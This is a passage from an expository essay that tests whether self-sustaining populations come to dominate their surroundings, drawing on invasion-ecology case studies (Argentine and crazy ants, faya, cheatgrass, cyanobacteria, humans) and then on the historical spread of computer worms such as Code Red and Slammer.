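Resident species can lower the limit further by competing with a newcomer, eating it or making it ill, which ecologists call "biotic resistance". In *A meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (2004), Jonathan Levine, Peter Adler and Stephanie Yelenik combined results from many experiments. They found that resident plants and plant-eating animals both had large negative effects on invading plants, and that more diverse communities resisted more strongly. But these effects rarely kept invaders out altogether. They concluded that residents mostly limit how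 abundant an invader becomes once it is established.

In terms of the logistic equation, resident species usually reduce an introduced species' carrying capacity, *K*, without pushing its growth rate, *r*, below zero. Even a healthy ecosystem is therefore unlikely to repel every intruder. This also counts against inferring dominance from self-sustaining capability, because a population can establish itself and then stay scarce among competitors it can't displace.

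The evidence for resistance extends beyond plants. France and Duffy (2006) concluded from their own work and earlier studies that local diversity generally makes invasion harder, including in communities with several levels of predators and prey.

#### Escaping enemies, and meeting new ones

Some introduced species become far more abundant abroad than at home. One common explanation, described by Suarez and colleagues (1999), is that these species have left behind the competitors, predators, parasites and diseases that used to keep their numbers down. Ecologists call the escape from predators, parasites and diseases "enemy release".

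Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley set out its logic for plants in *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis* (2002). Their argument needs three things to be true:

1. Enemies really do limit the plant's numbers in its native range.
2. In the new range, enemies do less damage to the newcomer than to the native plants it competes with.
3. The newcomer can turn this advantage into faster population growth.

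The second condition is plausible for enemies that specialise in one host, because an introduced plant's own specialists often stay behind and those on native plants rarely switch to it. It is less certain for generalists, such as deer or grasshoppers, which may eat whatever is available.

Charles Mitchell and Alison Power tested part of this in *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens* (2003). They compared the recorded diseases of 473 European plant species that now grow wild in the United States. On average, each species had 84% fewer kinds of fungus and 24% fewer kinds of virus in the United States than in Europe. Species that had escaped more of their diseases were also more likely to appear on official lists of harmful weeds.

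This is good evidence that plants lose enemies when they move, but weaker evidence that losing enemies makes them spread. A correlation across species can't show that a weed would have stayed rare if its fungi had come with it. Levine and colleagues found that resident herbivores held invading plants back about as much as resident competitors did, which also raises a doubt about the second condition. If local herbivores posed little threat to newcomers, the effect should have been smaller.

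*Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke et al., 2012) reviewed the evidence for six leading ideas about invasions. Enemy release had better support than biotic resistance or the tens rule, but support for all six weakened as more studies came in.

Any escape may also be temporary. The sea walnut, a comb jelly from the Atlantic coast of the Americas, reached the Black Sea in the early 1980s and multiplied enormously. It ate much of the zooplankton that anchovies eat and, according to Roy and colleagues, contributed to the collapse of the anchovy population. In 1997 another comb jelly, *Beroe ovata*, which eats sea walnuts, appeared in the Black Sea, and sea walnut numbers soon fell sharply. Roy and colleagues add that the sea walnut has not caused a similar anchovy collapse in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

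Local enemies can also adapt to a newcomer, especially when its population is dense. Felden and colleagues (2024) describe two opposing effects of disease on introduced populations. A population that has escaped its old diseases may put less energy into immunity and more into growth and reproduction. But introduced populations often descend from a few founders and live at high density, so a new disease may encounter many similar hosts close together.

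### The disappearing ants of New Zealand

Argentine ants seemed as if they would never stop spreading. People have carried them from South America to every continent except Antarctica, and in many places they drive out most other ants. Entomologists first detected them in New Zealand in Auckland in 1990, and the ants then spread widely. One forecast put their eventual cost at up to NZ$68 million a year.

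About twenty years later, Meghan Cooling and her colleagues at Victoria University of Wellington revisited sites with earlier records of the ants. *The widespread collapse of an invasive species* (Cooling, Hartley and colleagues, 2012) reported that the ants had disappeared from 40% of the sites surveyed. According to Live Science's *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand* (2011), the team had records from 150 sites, dating from between 1990 and 2008. The ants had vanished from 60 of these, and only small, sparse populations remained at more than 30 others.

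Cooling and colleagues estimated that a population survived for 14.1 years on average (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 15.3). Populations lasted longer where it was warmer and drier. The researchers expected climate change to prolong infestations by only a few years.

Other ants seemed to recover after Argentine ants disappeared. Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, reports that sites with more Argentine ants had fewer other ants foraging above ground. At formerly invaded sites in Auckland, however, the ant communities were indistinguishable from those at sites Argentine ants had never reached.

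#### Did the ants really collapse?

Scientists at Landcare Research, a New Zealand government research institute, doubted it. In *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011), the institute's Darren Ward gave three other explanations. Argentine ants often move their nests as the weather changes, so they may have left the survey area. Householders and pest controllers may have poisoned them. Or the searchers may have missed them, because existing methods had only a 50–60% chance of finding ants that were present.

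The last objection is serious because failed searches alone could account for all 60 sites where the team reported no ants. If ants still lived at all 150 sites, and the team searched each site once with a 50 to 60% chance of finding them, it would be expected to miss them at 60 to 75 sites. A second independent search of every site would have reduced the expected number of misses to between 24 and 38.

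If the team had simply missed Argentine ants at some sites, that wouldn't easily explain why other ant species recovered there, since those species should have stayed scarce if Argentine ants were still numerous. It also wouldn't easily explain why so many of the populations the team did find had shrunk. Something had probably reduced the Argentine ants at many sites, but the recovery doesn't show whether they collapsed naturally, were poisoned or moved down the road, because native ants would benefit in all three cases. The 40% figure deserves less confidence than the general finding of decline.

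#### What might have caused it

The researchers suspected that disease was causing New Zealand's Argentine ant populations to die out. According to Victoria University's announcement *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011), genetic work suggested that the ants came by way of Australia and probably descended from a single nest. Ants from different areas treated one another as nestmates, which helps Argentine ants form very large colonies. Their genetic similarity helped them spread, but it may also have left them all open to the same infection, according to the Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand* (2011).

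Low genetic diversity can't be the whole explanation, because Argentine ants in California also descend from few founders and have persisted there for more than a century. New Zealand's cooler, wetter climate may explain the difference, which would fit the finding that populations lasted longer in warm, dry places.

Later work found possible causes. *Invasive ants carry novel viruses in their new range* (2015) identified a previously unknown virus in Argentine ants from Argentina, Australia and New Zealand. The New Zealand ants also carried a strain of deformed wing virus, which kills honeybees. Both viruses appeared to be multiplying inside the ants, but the study did not show that either had destroyed a colony. In Argentina, the ants have survived with the new virus.

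There is better evidence that disease can destroy populations of another invasive ant, the tawny crazy ant. When researchers in Texas introduced a microscopic parasite into populations of this ant, those populations collapsed. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment with New Zealand's Argentine ants.

Another possibility is that the ants ate too much. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, built a model in which animals that eat several kinds of food invade a community one after another. In the model, an invader whose reproduction number is far above one wipes out the foods it exploits best and has to live on poorer ones. It may survive in this weakened state for some time, until a disease or some other change drives it extinct.

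In that case a virus could be the immediate cause of a collapse that overfeeding had made likely. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg include the decline of New Zealand's ants among those their theory might explain. The theory is hard to test from records of the collapse alone, because a researcher who arrives at the end will find the disease but may never learn what food was there before. But the model explains why very fast early growth could make a population less likely to last.

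### How common is boom and bust?

Ecologists have long known about crashes like this. Charles Elton, who helped found the study of invasions, described how Canadian pondweed became hugely abundant in Britain and then collapsed. It had choked canals and rivers in the mid-nineteenth century, and nobody ever established why it declined.

Daniel Simberloff and Leah Gibbons collected cases of established introduced species whose populations crashed in *Now you see them, now you don't!* (2004). Some crashes had a plausible cause, such as a new competitor or the exhaustion of a resource. In many others, the evidence for the crash was anecdotal and nobody had tested the proposed explanations. Simberloff and Gibbons thought that spontaneous collapses of established species were fairly rare, and they warned against using the possibility of a collapse as an excuse to do nothing about a harmful invader.

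The ecologist Lori Lach cautioned that thousands of other invasive species had not collapsed as New Zealand's invasive ants had, Zee News reported in *New Zealand's invasive ants vanishing* (2011).

Other ecologists think boom and bust is common. Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure it, as David Strayer and colleagues showed in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (2017). Researchers often compare the highest count in a series with the lowest count that follows. Suppose a bird's numbers vary between 50 and 200 from year to year, with no trend. A researcher using this method could report a 75% crash in a stable population. Strayer and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and found that it greatly exaggerated how often busts happen and how severe they are. They called for long, representative records and clear definitions.

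Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, responded to that call with forty years of bird counts from 53 wetlands in eastern Spain. The birds were native species that returned after the authorities protected the wetlands and regulated hunting. Oro and Tirabassi argue that the birds are a useful comparison because any boom and bust among them can't be due to their being foreign.

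Researchers divided each series of counts into periods with a steady average and looked at how the averages changed. Among 102 series for abundant birds, 77% showed at least one rise followed by a fall. Only 15% rose without falling back, and that group includes every series that could have followed a logistic curve.

How common boom and bust was in these wetlands also depends on the definition. A modest rise and fall is enough to count towards the 77%. Oro and Tirabassi applied a second, stricter test, in which a population had to start below 10 breeding pairs, average more than 50 at its peak, and end at less than half its peak level. Only 13 of the 102 series passed.

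A fall in one wetland might also just mean that the birds had moved to another. Oro and Tirabassi checked whether losses in one place matched gains elsewhere, and found clear evidence of this for only one species, the slender-billed gull. It seemed to alternate between two sites 20 kilometres apart. They could not rule out moves to wetlands outside the study area.

Most attempts to colonise a wetland did not lead to a boom. In another 538 series, the birds remained scarce and stayed for 4.3 years on average. Overall, only about 20% of colonisations led to long-term persistence. Field staff visited the wetlands almost daily in the breeding season, so they recorded many brief attempts that an occasional survey would have missed.

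## What lets some species remake their surroundings

Some populations do become enormous. The argument's fourth premise is that a population of that size controls its environment. Ants are a good test of this premise because they are extremely numerous and change the ground they live in.

### Twenty quadrillion ants

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) estimates that almost 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any moment, or about 2.5 million for every person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, which is more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as humans.

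Earlier estimates of the number of ants were based on the assumption that ants made up 1% of the world's insects. The insect total came from extrapolating insect densities in south-east England to all the land on Earth. Schultheiss and colleagues instead scaled up standardised ant counts from 489 studies. They had too little data to include northern forests or ants that live entirely underground, so the true number is probably higher than their estimate.

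Ants greatly affect other species. They can dig up as much as 13 tonnes of soil per hectare in a year and raise the supply of nutrients nearby tenfold. They also carry the seeds of many plants and eat large numbers of other small animals.

But no single species or colony controls the other ants. There are more than 15,700 named ant species and subspecies, and in most of them, workers attack ants from other colonies of their own kind. *Species Diversity and Distribution Patterns of the Ants of Amazonian Ecuador* (Ryder Wilkie, Mertl and Traniello, 2010) reports 489 species in samples from 0.16 square kilometres of rainforest. The little fire ant, which has driven out native ants in places where people introduced it, such as New Caledonia, was the most abundant species on the ground there. In this part of its native range, it lives alongside hundreds of other ant species.

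Many plants and soil animals depend on ants in the loose sense that they would suffer if all ants vanished. But they don't depend on any particular population, because when a colony dies, its neighbours move in and continue digging.

Totals for such large groups can mislead. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the soil holds about 10 quintillion arthropods, or roughly 500 for every ant. Mites and springtails make up 95% of that number. By weight, though, termites make up about 40% of soil arthropods and ants about 10%.

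### Range, abundance and the effect of each individual

Ecologists who compare invaders need some way to combine numbers with effects. The National Academies' *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) sets out a formula that Ingrid Parker and colleagues proposed in 1999:

I = R × A × E

*I* is the total impact, *R* is the area the species occupies, *A* is its abundance within that area, and *E* is the effect per individual or per unit of weight. The table compares two imaginary plant species, with *E* measured as the area of native vegetation that each individual replaces.

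| | Range (km²) | Plants per km² | Area replaced per plant (m²) | Total area replaced (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small herb | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Large tree | 100 | 50 | 400 | 2 |

The herb outnumbers the tree by 10 million to 5,000, but the tree has twice the impact, so ranking the two species by population would put the one with less impact first.

Range and abundance are fairly easy to measure. The effect per individual, *E*, is much harder, because an ecologist has to work out what the same place would be like without the invader. The formula also treats *E* as constant, although it can change with the invader's numbers. If a thousand ants per square metre can kill a crab but ten can't, no single value of *E* is right for both densities.

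### Engineers and transformers

Individuals can have large effects when they change physical conditions. In *Organisms as ecosystem engineers* (1994), Clive Jones, John Lawton and Moshe Shachak used the term "ecosystem engineers" for organisms that alter the supply of resources to other species by changing the physical state of living or non-living materials. Organisms that only provide resources by being eaten don't qualify. A beaver is an ecosystem engineer because its dam turns a stream into a pond, which drowns some plants and gives others somewhere to grow.

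Almost every organism changes its surroundings in some way. Trees cast shade, for example, and ants dig. Such changes are therefore little evidence of dominance unless they are also large and lasting.

In *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants*, Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues (2000) define a stricter category, "transformers", as invasive plants that change the character, condition, form or nature of an ecosystem over a substantial part of its area. Some transformers use up water or light, and others add nutrients, hold sand in place, or make fires more or less frequent. Like Blackburn and colleagues, they call a plant invasive whether or not it does harm. They estimate that 50–80% of invasive plants are pests or weeds and that perhaps 10% are transformers.

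The 10% figure is an expert judgement, not a count. Combined with the finding that about a quarter of established plant species spread, it suggests that of 1,000 plant species able to sustain themselves in a new country, about 250 would spread and about 25 would transform an ecosystem. These numbers are rough because the two estimates are based on somewhat different definitions of spread.

Whether a transformer keeps its position depends on how the change affects the transformer itself. A small addition to the logistic equation makes this clearer. Suppose the carrying capacity *K* is no longer fixed, because each member of the population creates room for *b* more:

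K = K₀ + bN

Growth stops when *N* equals *K*, which gives

N = K₀ / (1 − b)

With *K₀* at 1,000, a species that leaves its surroundings unchanged (*b* = 0) levels off at 1,000. If *b* is 0.5, it levels off at 2,000, and if *b* is 0.9, at 10,000. If *b* is 1 or more, growth continues until something outside the equation stops it. A species that makes its surroundings worse for itself, with *b* at −0.5, levels off at about 667.

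The equation leaves out competitors. A change that helps the species that made it can help competitors even more, so that species may do well at first and then be displaced by them.

### The tree that fertilised a volcano

*Myrica faya*, or faya, is a small evergreen tree from the Azores, Madeira and the Canary Islands. Portuguese immigrants took it to Hawaii in the late 1800s. Foresters planted it widely in the 1920s and 1930s, until they saw that it was taking over pastures. It had reached Hawaii Volcanoes National Park by 1961. Park staff removed 92,000 trees between 1973 and 1977, then largely gave up. *Biological Invasion by Myrica Faya in Hawai'i* (Vitousek and Walker, 1989) reports that faya covered 609 hectares of the park in 1977 and 12,200 hectares in 1985.

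Bacteria in faya's roots turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use. Young volcanic soil has most of the nutrients plants need but very little nitrogen, and no native plant with such bacteria was growing at these sites. Two native trees of the pea family that also host such bacteria lived within five kilometres, but their large seeds rarely travel. Birds, especially the introduced Japanese white-eye, eat faya's fruit and spread its seeds.

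In 1987 Peter Vitousek and colleagues set out three conditions for concluding that faya had changed the ecosystem through nitrogen. Vitousek and Walker found that it met all of them:

- Nitrogen had to be in short supply. When the researchers added it as fertiliser, the trunks of the dominant native tree, ōhi'a, thickened more than three times as fast.
- Faya had to add a lot of it. Where faya was dense, it added 18 kilograms per hectare a year, compared with 0.2 from all native organisms and less than 4 from rain.
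- Other plants had to be able to use it. Strawberry guava seedlings grew almost twice as heavy in soil from under faya as in soil from under ōhi'a.

So one species did change the conditions in which the others grew. But the response of strawberry guava, another aggressive invader, suggests a problem for faya. A plant that makes its own nitrogen has its greatest advantage where nitrogen is scarce, and faya was ending that scarcity. Vitousek and Walker predicted that if other plants eventually replaced faya, the richer soil would favour a wider range of introduced species.

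An insect outbreak began killing faya in the late 1980s. *Understory Succession Following a Dieback of Myrica faya* (Adler, D'Antonio and Tunison, 1998) compared the plants under live and dead trees. Introduced grasses covered 2.3% of the ground under live trees and 14.1% under dead ones. Native shrubs and herbs covered 4.8% under live trees and 15.2% under dead ones, but a single native sedge accounted for most of that difference, and native shrubs failed to grow from seed.

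The outcome partly fits the prediction, but the explanation may be wrong. Under dead trees, introduced grasses covered less ground where the soil had more nitrogen. Adler and colleagues suggest that richer soil may indicate where faya had cast the deepest shade. Total nitrogen was the same under live and dead trees, so faya's change to the soil persisted after the trees died but did not protect them.

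Introduced grasses in the same park show how such a feedback can fade. The grasses invaded woodland there in the 1960s. By the 1990s they had made the soil release usable nitrogen two to four times faster, which helped the grasses. When researchers returned years later, the rate had fallen back to its pre-invasion level. A planting experiment showed that faya gained most from the poorer soil, and native species did not recover.

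According to D'Antonio, Yelenik and Mack (2017), an invader's dominance is likely to be temporary when seeds of possible replacements are widespread and the invasion hasn't drastically altered the physical environment or the soil's stable store of organic matter. The replacements may themselves be invaders, so the end of one species' dominance doesn't necessarily restore the old ecosystem.

### Cheatgrass and fire

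Cheatgrass, an annual grass from Eurasia, affects its own prospects much more favourably. In the dry sagebrush country of the western United States, bare ground between the shrubs used to slow fires. Cheatgrass fills these gaps and dries out in summer, so fire can spread from shrub to shrub. Fire kills the main shrub, Wyoming big sagebrush, which can return only from seed produced by unburned plants nearby. Cheatgrass grows back quickly, using the water and nutrients that the dead plants no longer take up, and then fuels the next fire.

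In *Non-native grass invasion drives biodiversity loss after a single fire*, Mahood, Balch and colleagues cite estimates that intact sagebrush burns about once every 100 to 342 years. Land dominated by annual grasses and other annual plants burns about every 78 years, and possibly every 3 to 5 years in some places.

Even on favourable sites, sagebrush needs about 15 years to regrow to mature size. If fires strike at random, the chance that a site goes 15 years without burning is about 93% when the average interval between fires is 200 years, 83% when it is 78 years, and only 5% when it is 5 years. Frequent fire can explain why sagebrush disappears from the places that burn most often. At an interval of 78 years, most sites would have time to recover, so something else must be limiting the shrubs there.

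Mahood and colleagues surveyed sites in northern Nevada that had burned only once since 1984, between 4 and 32 years before the survey. Native plant diversity and the cover of native perennial herbs were no higher at the older burns, where the researchers had expected to find more native plants. Both were lower where annual grasses covered more ground. The researchers concluded that competition from the grasses would probably keep native plants from recovering even if managers prevented further fires.

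The study compared different sites at one time rather than following the same sites for decades, so unnoticed differences between them could have hidden some recovery. It also covered only warm, dry, low-lying land. On cooler, wetter sites with plenty of native perennial grasses, cheatgrass can be abundant after a fire and then decline.

Cheatgrass now covers at least 15% of the ground across nearly a third of the region, about 210,000 square kilometres. That land is about twice as likely to burn as land with less cheatgrass. Part of the difference must arise because fires also help cheatgrass spread, but this kind of feedback loop lets an invader keep the land it has gained.

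### The crazy ants of Christmas Island

Yellow crazy ants reached Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, before the Second World War, but they stayed scarce and had no visible effect for decades. In 1989 researchers found the first supercolony, a huge group of nests whose workers don't fight one another. By 2001 supercolonies occupied about 25 square kilometres, a quarter of the island's rainforest, with thousands of ants per square metre in places.

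The red land crab, which eats seedlings and fallen leaves, is the most important animal on the forest floor. Crazy ants spray formic acid over the crabs' eyes and mouthparts, and most of the crabs die within two days. *Invasional 'meltdown' on an oceanic island* (O'Dowd, Green and Lake, 2003) compared six pairs of invaded and uninvaded sites, with the sites in each pair no more than 200 metres apart.

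| | Uninvaded forest | Invaded forest |
|---|---|---|
| Crab burrows per 80 m² | 96 | 2 |
| Dead crabs per 80 m² | 0 | 52 |
| Ground covered by leaf litter | 43% | 87% |
| Seedlings per 80 m² | 45 | 1,376 |
| Seedling species per 80 m² | 6 | 22 |
| Scale insects per 20 cm of stem | 8 | 115 |
| Canopy trees with dieback | 18% | 51% |

Researchers didn't choose which sites the ants invaded, so the comparison alone can't prove that the ants caused every difference. Earlier experiments add evidence, because seedlings and leaf litter changed in similar ways when ecologists kept crabs out of small plots. O'Dowd and colleagues had also regularly visited the invaded sites before the ants arrived there only one or two years earlier.

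The ants owe much of their success to scale insects, which suck sap from trees and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew that crazy ants eat. Each insect does better when the other is common, so their numbers rise together. Honeydew also feeds a black mould that covers leaves and blocks light. The mould and the loss of sap both harm the trees. Killing crabs also helps the ants, which eat the crabs and nest in their empty burrows.

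The ants had gone from scarce to dominant without gaining any new ability that researchers know of. They could always kill crabs, but they killed enough to change the forest only at high density. Up to a third of the island's red crabs died within several years, including some that lived in uninvaded forest but encountered supercolonies on their annual walk to the sea.

The ants' dependence on scale insects also gave people a way to fight them. Poison bait kills the ants, but they return from places that are hard to reach, and Parks Australia, which manages the island's national park, says it has to repeat the treatment every few years. It therefore released a tiny Malaysian wasp that lays its eggs inside one kind of scale insect. Scale insect numbers fell, although the agency couldn't yet tell how much this had weakened the supercolonies. In August 2024, it was still treating supercolonies,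 using an uncrewed helicopter to target 76 hectares of forest (Parks Australia, 2024).

The crabs now seem to be doing well. More than 100 million were on the move in November 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Red crabs begin annual march to sea on Australia's Christmas Island* (2026). Suárez (2026), in *Millones de cangrejos rojos hicieron su migración anual*, reports that the population doubled in five years after an invasive species was controlled. Few young crabs survive in some years and enormous numbers do in others, so ant control may not explain all of the increase. Even so, the ants' hold on a quarter of the forest was reversible, although people have to keep working to prevent the ants from taking over again.

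### Oxygen and the cyanobacteria

Cyanobacteria have changed the planet more than any other organism, though the change took unusually long. These microbes use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. They were doing so by about 2.4 billion years ago, and some chemical traces in older rocks suggest they had started several hundred million years earlier.

At first, very little of the oxygen stayed in the air. Dissolved iron, volcanic gases and other substances reacted with it as fast as the microbes produced it. Oxygen could build up only when production exceeded removal, much as a population grows only when additions exceed losses. Geologists still argue about whether production rose or removal slowed. The atmosphere gained a small but lasting amount of oxygen around 2.4 to 2.3 billion years ago, and reached concentrations close to today's nearly two billion years later.

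If the microbes started 300 million years before the first lasting rise in oxygen and divided only once a week, they went through more than 15 billion generations before that rise. They were self-sustaining throughout, but the amount of material that could absorb their waste limited their effect.

The new atmosphere both helped and harmed cyanobacteria. Oxygen poisoned many of the microbes that lived alongside them, and it allowed cells to get far more energy from food. But it interferes with the enzyme that cyanobacteria use to capture carbon dioxide, and it disables the one that many of them use to fix nitrogen. Some species now fix nitrogen only in special cells that keep oxygen out, and others do it at night.

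Oxygen also made larger competitors and grazers possible. Algae and land plants now do most of the world's photosynthesis, although their chloroplasts descend from cyanobacteria that other cells engulfed. A species can therefore change its surroundings permanently without controlling what follows. Cyanobacteria changed the air, but they never controlled what other organisms did with it, and they could not stop producing oxygen when it harmed them.

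### How supercolonies help Argentine ants

Crazy ants can live at such high densities because ants from different nests don't fight, and this is also important to Argentine ants. In their native South America, Argentine ants from nearby nests often fight, but in California, ants from nests hundreds of kilometres apart usually treat each other as nestmates.

David Holway, Andrew Suarez and Ted Case tested how aggression between nests affects Argentine ant colonies in *Loss of intraspecific aggression in the success of a widespread invasive social insect* (1998). They paired small laboratory colonies, some from nests that fought each other and some from nests that didn't. The peaceful pairs lost fewer workers, collected more food, and ended up with more young and more workers.

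A small drop in worker deaths can decide whether a nest grows. Suppose a nest adds 10% to its workforce each week and loses 7% to age and accidents, so it grows by 3%. If fights with neighbours of its own species kill another 3%, it doesn't grow at all. A nest that avoids those deaths can send the extra workers to food, which is how Argentine ants usually beat native ants. Argentine workers rarely have to fight alone, though a single one often loses to a native ant.

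Biologists disagree about how the ants became so tolerant. Ants recognise nestmates by waxy chemicals on their bodies, and the mix is partly inherited. One explanation is that introduced populations descend from so few founders that most nests smell alike. Another is that natural selection removed the rarer smells. Where nests are crowded, a colony with an unusual smell gets into more fights and is more likely to die out.

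Each worker in a supercolony responds to the ants and scents around it, without central direction. Workers tolerate ants from their own supercolony but fight those from others. California has several Argentine ant supercolonies, and where they meet near San Diego, workers die in huge numbers. Tolerance within a supercolony also doesn't guarantee that a population will last, as the decline of New Zealand's Argentine ants showed.

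### Humans

People are the strongest evidence for inferring dominance from self-sustaining capability, because they have come to control conditions almost everywhere. Farmland covers more than a third of the world's land. People and their livestock together weigh more than twenty times as much as all wild mammals, and whether elephants or tigers survive in a given place now depends largely on human decisions.

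A species' total mass doesn't explain its ability to remake its surroundings. Schultheiss and colleagues use an estimate of about 60 million tonnes for the carbon in human bodies, roughly 0.01% of the carbon in all living things.

The ability to persist and reproduce doesn't explain why some species remake their surroundings either. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming only in the last 12,000 years or so. As a rough illustration, suppose the population grew from 10,000 to 5 million in the 290,000 years before farming. It would have doubled about once every 32,000 years, and with 25-year generations, its reproduction number would have averaged about 1.0005. The real population must have risen and fallen many times, but for most of its history humanity sustained itself while barely growing.

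Humans did damage even when they lived by hunting and gathering. They burned vegetation to make hunting easier. Most of Australia's largest animals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, and many of the Americas' largest mammals by about 11,000 years ago, in both cases after people arrived. Researchers still dispute how much of this was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate. If people caused even half of these losses, a few million hunters and gatherers had a larger effect per head than almost any other animal.

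In *Ecology in an anthropogenic biosphere* (2015), the ecologist Erle Ellis argues that humans' ability to transform their environment comes more from how their societies change than from their biology. He emphasises cumulative culture, in which people learn techniques from others and improve them, so that each generation starts with more than the last. A crow may work out how to bend a wire into a hook, but it doesn't inherit a large stock of tools and techniques built up by earlier crows. Culture can also change far faster than genes, which helps to explain why people's effect on the planet grew so quickly while their bodies stayed much the same.

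Cooperation between strangers makes more of this knowledge usable. Ants in a colony are usually close relatives, and ants in a supercolony smell alike even when they aren't. People trade with strangers and rely on skills they don't have themselves. A farmer can use a steel plough without knowing how to smelt iron.

The third element in Ellis's account is energy from outside the body. A human body runs on about 100 watts. The average person now also uses more than 2,000 watts from fuels and electricity, over twenty times as much. In Parker and colleagues' formula, *E* can therefore grow enormously while the number of people stays the same. An ant colony can't do this, because the work it does is limited by the food its members eat.

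The changes people made to their surroundings also helped them make further changes. Land that supports one hunter-gatherer can often support a hundred farmers or more, and larger, better-connected populations had more people who could invent things and pass them on. In terms of the earlier equation, people kept raising their own carrying capacity. The human population grew from perhaps 5 million at the start of farming to a billion around 1800 and 8 billion in 2022.

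The feedback has sometimes harmed people. Irrigation left so much salt in the fields of southern Mesopotamia that farmers may have had to switch from wheat to barley, which tolerates salt better. Burning coal and oil provided most of the extra energy behind the latest growth. It is also warming the climate that farms depend on, an effect that nobody planned and no government can stop alone.

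## Computer worms and botnets that last for years

Unlike people, a computer worm usually can't raise its own carrying capacity. It runs only on machines with particular weaknesses, and manufacturers and owners determine how many such machines exist. Worms provide the longest record of software replicating without human help. They have copied themselves across the internet since 1988, and some kept spreading for years after their authors abandoned them or were taken into custody.

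### Why a worm stops growing

In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through web servers that ran a flawed version of Microsoft's software. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the logistic equation to its growth. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that already carry the worm, then

da/dt = ra(1 − a)

Here *r* is the number of machines that each infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, and the carrying capacity is the number of vulnerable machines. Code Red tried internet addresses at random. Early on, nearly every vulnerable machine it found was uninfected. Once half of the vulnerable machines carried the worm, half of those it found were already infected, and that share kept rising as the worm spread.

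Code Red infected about 359,000 machines on its first day, and the best fit for that day was an *r* of 1.8. At this rate, a worm starting from one machine would take about five and a half hours to infect 5% of those machines, but only another three and a quarter hours to reach 95%.

An earlier version of Code Red had barely spread. Because of a programming mistake, every copy worked through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly retried machines that older copies had tried. Infections grew linearly instead of exponentially. The corrected version appeared six days later.

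For a worm that guesses addresses, the growth rate and the carrying capacity are linked, because each guess is less likely to succeed when fewer machines are vulnerable. Code Red's author programmed it to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July and start again on 1 August. When it returned, *r* was only about 0.7. The program was the same, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of what it was in July. Administrators had fixed the others by then.

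Patching on that scale slows a worm but may not get rid of it. Staniford and colleagues' equation assumes that infected machines stay infected. If owners instead clean a fraction *μ* of them per hour but leave them vulnerable, the infected share of vulnerable machines levels off at 1 − *μ*/*r*. The table uses Code Red's initial *r* and an invented cleaning rate of 10% per hour.

| Machines patched | Growth rate *r* | Share of all the original machines infected |
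|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 94% |
| 60% | 0.72 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.09 | 0 |

In this example the worm survives until patching reaches about 94%, at which point *r* falls below the cleaning rate.

Code Red survived partly by luck. It should have been dormant everywhere in late July, but some infected machines with the wrong date kept it going. In August an unrelated worm called Code Red II began competing for the same servers and held the original back for a while. Code Red II shut itself down on 1 October, as its author had intended, but the original kept returning every month.

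Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, spread much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a total of at least 75,000. The researchers' monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses, but a flaw in how Slammer chose its targets kept the monitors from detecting others.

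Going from one machine to 75,000 takes just over 16 doublings, or about two minutes and twenty seconds at Slammer's initial pace. If the doubling had continued for another two and a quarter minutes, there would have been more copies than the roughly 4.3 billion internet addresses. Instead, growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies' traffic clogged the networks they were spreading through and few uninfected targets were left.

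Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes according to Moore and colleagues, or every 23 minutes according to the fit above. Yet Code Red probably infected several times as many machines as Slammer, because more machines had the flaw it exploited.

Defenders had little effect on how many machines Slammer infected. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it. Many networks began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had reached almost every machine it could infect.

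### Why mass worms became rarer

Outbreaks like these were common at the time. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, charts major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023 by type of attacker. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks, including WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

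Researchers could see the change by 2009. In *Know Your Enemy*, Leder and Werner (2009) called 2003 and 2004 the big years for worms that spread across wide networks, and wrote that the next similar one, Conficker, came about four years later.

Halstead and Righetti argue that by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm is now finding a very powerful exploit, meaning a way of using a software flaw to take over a machine. For a worm to spread widely and quickly, the exploit has to work on common software without anyone clicking on anything. They worry that AI will put such exploits within reach of many more people.

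Better security probably explains only part of the decline. Criminals who wanted money had good reason to avoid worms that attracted news coverage, and a chart of major attacks would leave out quieter ones. But the scarcity of suitable exploits is hard to explain without better security. Automatic updates, and firewalls that block unwanted connections, reduced the number of personal computers a worm could reach and infect.

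### Why counts of infected addresses mislead

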